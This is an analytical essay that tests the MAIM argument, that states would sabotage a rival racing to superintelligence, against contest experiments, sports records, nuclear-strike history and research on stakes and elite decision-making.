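In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They were writing about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They called the stand-off they expected Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack on the other and survive.

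Their claim resembles Chowdhury and Gürtler's conclusion that most sabotage is aimed at the most able player, but it concerns governments rather than employees and footballers. They base it on features of AI rather than on contest research, so the experiments and sports records offer a partly independent check. That check is good only as far as rivalry between states resembles the contests economists have studied.

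### Why rivals might attack

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. In their view, the most plausible way to gain such a lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. Rivals would see a state doing this as a threat to their existence and would have a strong incentive to disrupt the work.

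*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the proposal's means of attack as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes with physical weapons. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument as a claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will therefore attack its data centres or their power supply. The step from fear to attack needs the most support, because states often fear a rival's weapons without attacking the factories that make them.

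Several critics doubt that governments would sabotage a rival's AI projects. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that the proposal for mutual sabotage lacks conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear red line. He and Delaney also question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China were probably only months apart when they wrote in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that automated AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Their evidence is mostly that AI companies plan to automate research and that company leaders expect this to speed up progress. This is weak support for a forecast, but governments may act on the possibility alone.

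Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis also suggest that states may lack the foresight to consider drastic measures. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little foresight, since their job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. This is a convincing argument that states will prepare attacks, but political leaders usually decide whether to launch them. American officials drew up several plans against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but no president carried one out.

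Hendrycks and Khoja name recursion itself as the red line that would justify sabotage, and add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The vague threat may have deterred such an attack, or rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid in peacetime anyway.

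Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation object that the threat of sabotage might not stop a determined state, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. This is a serious objection to MAIM as a way of preventing superintelligence, but it is not a reason to expect fewer attacks, because if the leader ignores the threat, its rivals have to attack or let it finish.

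### Two rivals or several

Many discussions of the AI race treat it as a contest between the United States and China. Without C, the points example also has two competitors, A on 10 points and B on 8. B wins only if he adds 3 and A adds nothing, which happens a quarter of the time. If he first takes 2 points from A, he wins half the time. The attack raises his chance of winning by 0.25, compared with 0.146 when C shared the benefit, and nobody else can make it for him. Having fewer rivals therefore strengthens the laggard's incentive to sabotage the leader.

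Having only two competitors strengthens the leader's incentive even more. If A takes 2 points from B, B can reach at most 9 points and A is certain to win, so A also gains 0.25. With three competitors, A gained only 0.125 from the same attack, less than B gained from attacking A. By this arithmetic, both sides in a race between two powers have equal reason to attack, so other factors must determine which of them does.

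The best laboratory evidence is also less useful for a two-power race. Underdogs in the Bonn experiment could choose whether to sabotage the favourite or each other, but China and the United States have no such choice if each regards the other as its only serious rival. The closest comparisons are then football and judo, where weaker competitors broke the rules more often, at least partly because they had the ball less or had more attacks to fend off. Neither reason has an obvious counterpart among states.

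Hendrycks and Khoja think that recursion would alarm even a leader's allies, who would also suffer if its developers lost control of the system. That would increase the number of possible attackers, but each could wait for another to act. The United States, for example, left Israel to bomb Syria's reactor alone. The more states share a danger, the more likely it is that only a few frightened ones will attack, and those may not be the states closest behind the leader.

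### One winner, several winners or none

Rivals have the most reason to attack the leader when first place is worth much more than second. Wildeford and Hendrycks disagree partly about how much more it is worth. If a state a few months behind could still build systems good enough to defend itself, second place would be worth nearly as much as first. The more important gap might then be between second and third, because the third state could be left dependent on the others. In the points example, B would then do better to attack C, the weaker rival. A government that expects several winners may therefore spend more effort keeping others out of the leading group than pulling the leader back.

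If superintelligence instead gives one state lasting dominance, the gap between winning and losing is as large as it can be. That would give rivals a strong incentive to attack the leader. This is also the most speculative part of the case, because nobody knows how much a state would lose by building superintelligence second.

States may also want nobody to win, a goal that no contestant in the laboratory could have. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM assumes "a form of defensive realism", the view in international relations that states care first about survival. A frightened government may gain a great deal if a rival's project stops, whereas an employee who sabotages a colleague to win a promotion gains nothing if the firm then leaves the post empty.

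This changes the prediction that rivals will leave a leader alone once they can't catch up. Suppose B would lose 100 if A won, and an attack that costs B 5 has a 30% chance of stopping A's project for good. The attack is worth 25 to B on average, even if B has no hope of winning. In a race that someone can halt, a large lead may therefore provoke attacks from rivals who would give up in a tournament. Hendrycks and Khoja reason similarly that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

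Stopping a project permanently is difficult, however. Most attacks on nuclear facilities delayed the work, sometimes by only a few months, and an attack that causes only a short delay is worth much less than 30% of the prize. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on inspections.

### A lead that rivals can see and reach

An intelligence agency has to infer a rival's position from satellite images, intercepted messages and equipment purchases, rather than read it off a scoreboard. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that poor visibility undermines the deterrence proposal, since rivals may not know who is close to superintelligence and a sudden advance may surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that visibility is poor, but think this makes states more likely to attack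 early or by mistake.

The contest evidence supports both of them to some extent. Participants in the experiment by Gürtler and colleagues seemed to feel safer taking a lead when nobody could see the scores. Hiding the scores makes an attack less valuable but does not remove the reason for it. Suppose B knows that one of his two rivals has 10 points and the other has 8, but not which is which. Taking 2 points from one at random raises his chance of winning by 0.104 on average, compared with 0.146 if he could identify the leader. Poor visibility therefore protects the real leader but puts other competitors at more risk. These include any who wrongly look strong, as Germany's nuclear programme did to the Allies.

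A saboteur could probably erase a lead of a few months. If recursion then widened the lead quickly, rivals would have the most reason to attack just before the leader began recursion, and less and less once it was too far ahead to stop. Abecassis argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals who want to stop the leader would have to attack while the evidence of danger is still weak, which makes an attack harder to justify and a mistake more likely.

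Such an attack also has to work. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, identifies this as one of the proposal's key assumptions. Rivals must be able to monitor progress towards some level of capability, and stopping a project at that level must forestall smarter-than-human AI. In laboratory contests, the damage is guaranteed. If it were uncertain in the points example, with a prize spread of 100 and an attack that costs 5, B should attack only if he expects to succeed more than about a third of the time (the cost of 5 divided by the 14.6 he gains from a successful attack). The raid on Osiraq succeeded, while the first commando raid on the Norwegian plant and Iraq's missile attack on Dimona failed.

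### Who has the means

Every player in Bonn could send the same harmful "B" at the same price, and every designer on Threadless could give the same zero stars. States differ enormously in their ability to harm each other, and in the nuclear cases this difference usually favoured the leader.

AI may be easier to attack than nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that developing advanced AI required billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. They described security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax", and the supply chains for the best chips as fragile enough for powerful states to block for months or years. A state can exploit these weaknesses without leading in AI: Russia has the missiles and hackers to damage an American data centre, however poor its own models are. If the means of attack don't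 depend on success in the race, AI laggards have better opportunities for sabotage than most nuclear laggards had.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that better AI-enabled surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Rivals would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting a project takes time and resources away from research, so a leader who hardened its data centres would lose ground. That is plausible for a private company in a close race, but less so for a government willing to pay for both security and research.

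The leader may also be the best saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja say that superior AI could produce comprehensively destructive cyberweapons. In Chen's model of promotions, a worker who excels at both work and sabotage may draw fewer attacks than one who is good only at the job. The model concerns office workers, but the reasoning applies wherever the same ability helps a competitor to win and to do damage. The leader also has tools that its rivals lack, such as the American controls on chip sales to China.

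### Retaliation instead of a referee

In sport, a referee or steward punishes sabotage whether the victim is strong or weak, and the rules limit the penalty in advance. When one state sabotages another, the victim decides on the punishment, and a strong victim can punish more severely. A war may follow that harms each side more than winning the race would have helped it.

The risk of retaliation can remove the incentive to attack, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that winning is worth 100 more than losing, and that an attack costs 5. If attacking A raises B's chance of winning by 0.146, the attack is worth 14.6 to B, a net gain of 9.6. Now suppose that A traces the attack half the time and then retaliates, costing B 40. B's expected loss from retaliation is 20, which is more than the 9.6 gain, so B should not attack.

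| Attack | Value of the better chance | Cost of the attack | Expected retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on A, never traced | 14.6 | 5 | 0 | +9.6 |
| B on A, traced half the time, retaliation of 40 | 14.6 | 5 | 20 | −10.4 |
| A on B, traced half the time, retaliation of 10 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 | +2.5 |

With retaliation of 40, B should attack only if he thinks A will trace fewer than about 24% of attacks (9.6 divided by 40). In the last row, B can hit back only a quarter as hard, so A, the leader, gains from attacking even though a better chance of winning is worth less to A than to B. Unequal power to retaliate can therefore reverse the prediction that rivals attack whoever is ahead.

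The result also depends on the other assumptions. If A and B were the only competitors, an attack would be worth 25 to B, exactly the sum of its cost of 5 and the expected retaliation of 20. A small change in any of these guesses would then determine whether he attacks.

Some evidence from contests supports the idea that fear of retaliation restrains attackers. In the Bonn contests, sabotage generally fell when players could see who had sabotaged them, but favourites could not retaliate more strongly than anyone else. The finding that Wikipedia editors spared people likely to retaliate is more informative on this point.

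Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would fail where nuclear deterrence succeeded, partly because states cannot be sure who carried out an attack or whether retaliation will follow. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the proposal does not depend on either, because a state will hesitate to build superintelligence if it expects to lose the project, whoever destroys it. This is a reasonable answer about the state that is building, but it leaves out the state deciding whether to attack, which does care whether the victim can identify it. If the threat of retaliation deters that state, the builder has less reason to fear sabotage. Sabotage is more likely when attacks are hard to trace, even if the resulting stand-off is less stable than the nuclear one.

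Covert interference is much more plausible than an air strike, because corrupted data or a failed cooling system might look like an accident, while it is obvious who launched a missile.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison fits their point that an attacker may act before its rival succeeds. But Iran was weaker and had no nuclear weapons, so in that case the leader was attacking a laggard. Of the attacks on nuclear facilities described earlier, only Iraq's wartime missile attack on Dimona targeted a state that probably already had nuclear weapons. Because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, an open attack by either on the other's data centres would be far riskier than the raids on Iraq, Syria or Iran.

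### Larger stakes

Laboratory contests offered small prizes, while Hendrycks and colleagues think that the survival of states might depend on the AI race. Larger stakes would presumably lead to more sabotage, and sabotage did appear to rise with the prize in the wage experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, on Threadless and in Spanish football.

Research on very large stakes is less common. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on problems that people often get wrong. Some could earn a $1.30 bonus for correct answers and others $130, more than their typical monthly income. The larger bonus led students to spend about 40% longer on the problems, but they made about as many mistakes as the small-bonus group on five of the six types of task. With the larger bonus, 40% to 90% of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. A panel of 68 researchers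 had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter.

The experiment did not involve sabotage or a contest, but it bears on whether an attacker would pick the right target. One problem asks for the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive test. The disease is rare, so most positive tests are false alarms and the correct answer is about 8%, but people usually guess far higher. Intelligence about a rival's AI programme poses the same kind of problem. Suppose a rival is really close to superintelligence in 5% of the cases an agency reviews, and warning signs appear in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. A warning would then be right only about 30% of the time. If officials make the same error as the students, they will overestimate the danger, and knowing how much is at stake won't necessarily correct them. Governments do have trained analysts who can spend months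 on one question, which may help more than money did.

Stakes seem to matter more when people play against each other. Enke and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger payments moved participants closer to the choices that game theory predicts. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In theory, a selfish person should accept any offer, because punishing the proposer by rejecting it costs money. Behaviour moved closer to this prediction when the sums were large.

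If sabotage follows the same pattern, larger stakes would make competitors behave more as the theory predicts, attacking whoever it is most profitable to attack. In the wage experiment, sabotage rose only about half as fast with the prize as the model predicted, so the response could be stronger at larger stakes. Larger stakes might also make angry retaliation rarer, if people are less willing to punish others when they would lose a lot by doing so. But states often retaliate to deter future attacks, and they would still have that reason at higher stakes.

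*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combines 31 studies that varied the stakes in bargaining experiments. Only a handful of experiments have varied the prize in contests with sabotage, and none of those described earlier offered a prize close to a month's income.

Even a reliable estimate for larger prizes would not settle how AI powers would behave, because the harm from retaliation may grow with the prize. Suppose the prize in the illustrative case is worth 10,000 instead of 100, while an attack still costs 5 and A still traces half of all attacks. If retaliation still costs B 40, he expects to gain 1,435 by attacking. If it costs him 40% of the prize, he expects to lose 545. A hundredfold larger prize can therefore make an attack much more or much less attractive, depending on how much harm the victim can do in return. Hendrycks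 and Khoja imagine a leader whose new weapons might end nuclear deterrence, which would make waiting very dangerous for its rivals. Their critics can answer that a nuclear war would be at least as bad for the attacker as losing the race.

### Students, officials and governments

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students, while presidents and their advisers would decide whether to attack an AI project. Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He made 162 comparisons of how much a change in the question or scenario altered each group's answers. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on ordinary people in 39 of them, and in only 19 (12%) after a correction for running so many tests. He also found that elites and the American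 public gave similar answers on foreign policy once he adjusted for demographic differences.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed both results but found a problem with the conclusion about experiments. After they removed 23 unsuitable comparisons, 139 remained. The change in the scenario had a statistically significant effect on ordinary people in only 28 of these, and on elites in only 30. If a change affects neither group, the two groups will appear to respond alike.

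Where the change did affect ordinary people, elites responded differently in 43% of cases, and where it affected elites, the figure was 63%. These percentages are probably too high, because selecting cases with a clear effect on elites also picks out those where chance made the elites look unusual. Many of the elite samples were small, which makes this more likely. Guntermann and Lenz warn that there are too few cases for strong conclusions.

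These comparisons make it hard to dismiss the laboratory findings just because the participants were students, but they give much less reason to think officials would respond as strongly. Two groups can respond in the same direction and still differ significantly if one responds much more than the other, so Kertzer's method is more informative about the size of an effect than about whether it exists.

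Governments also make decisions differently from the individuals in a survey. A student could sabotage a rival in a few seconds, whereas a government would need to find a target, develop the means to attack it and persuade several officials, any of whom might object. These requirements probably reduce attacks made out of spite or curiosity, but they may not reduce calculated ones, since the agencies that prepare attacks exist to look for opportunities. A small group of advisers can also persuade one another to make a mistake, though two-hour experiments with strangers provide little evidence about this.

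### Why the evidence supports a direction but not a rate

People who expect attacks on an AI leader can cite the preference for stronger targets found in Bonn, among the people marking envelopes and, with weaker evidence, on Threadless. Competitors have an incentive to attack in any contest where they must beat one strong rival to win a valuable prize, and the incentive grows with the prize. If a government fears another's victory as much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, it may attack even when it has no chance of winning itself.

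People who doubt that the findings carry over can point out that the attackers in these studies all faced small penalties and had the same means of attack as their rivals. Where the strongest rival can also do the most damage, the same weighing of gains against risks gives a laggard reason to hold back and may give the leader reason to attack. The nuclear record fits this pattern better than it fits laggards attacking the leader. The doubters have the stronger case on open strikes against a nuclear-armed state, but the contest findings are more relevant to covert interference that the victim would struggle to trace, because the risk of retaliation is closer to what it was in the laboratory.

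The laboratory and Threadless results therefore support the claim that, other things being equal, a rival who becomes the main obstacle to a valuable prize becomes a more attractive target. A greater risk of retaliation makes that rival less attractive, though the evidence for this comes mostly from theory and from a few comparisons of hidden and visible attackers. The findings support only the direction of these effects, and researchers could not transfer their sizes to states.

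The amount of sabotage depends heavily on how difficult and risky an attack is and on how often someone has the chance to make one. Student players in Bonn used about half of their opportunities, while stewards found jockeys guilty of interference in less than 1% of rides. These rates don't measure how ruthless each group is, because the students could harm a rival by choosing an option on a screen, while a jockey has to be beside his rival and risks a suspension. The rates also use different units, since one is per opportunity and the other is per ride.

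Estimating how often states would attack a leading AI project would require a count of the occasions on which a state could have attacked one and chose not to. The nuclear cases do not supply such a count. Fuhrmann and Kreps list the attacks and plans they found, but no one can list every week in which a government decided to leave a rival alone. Their list may also omit covert attacks. Contests would not provide estimates of the main quantities in the illustrative case either. Governments would have to judge the chance of tracing an attack on an AI developer, the likely retaliation and the value of finishing first, and they have never had to act on those judgements in public.
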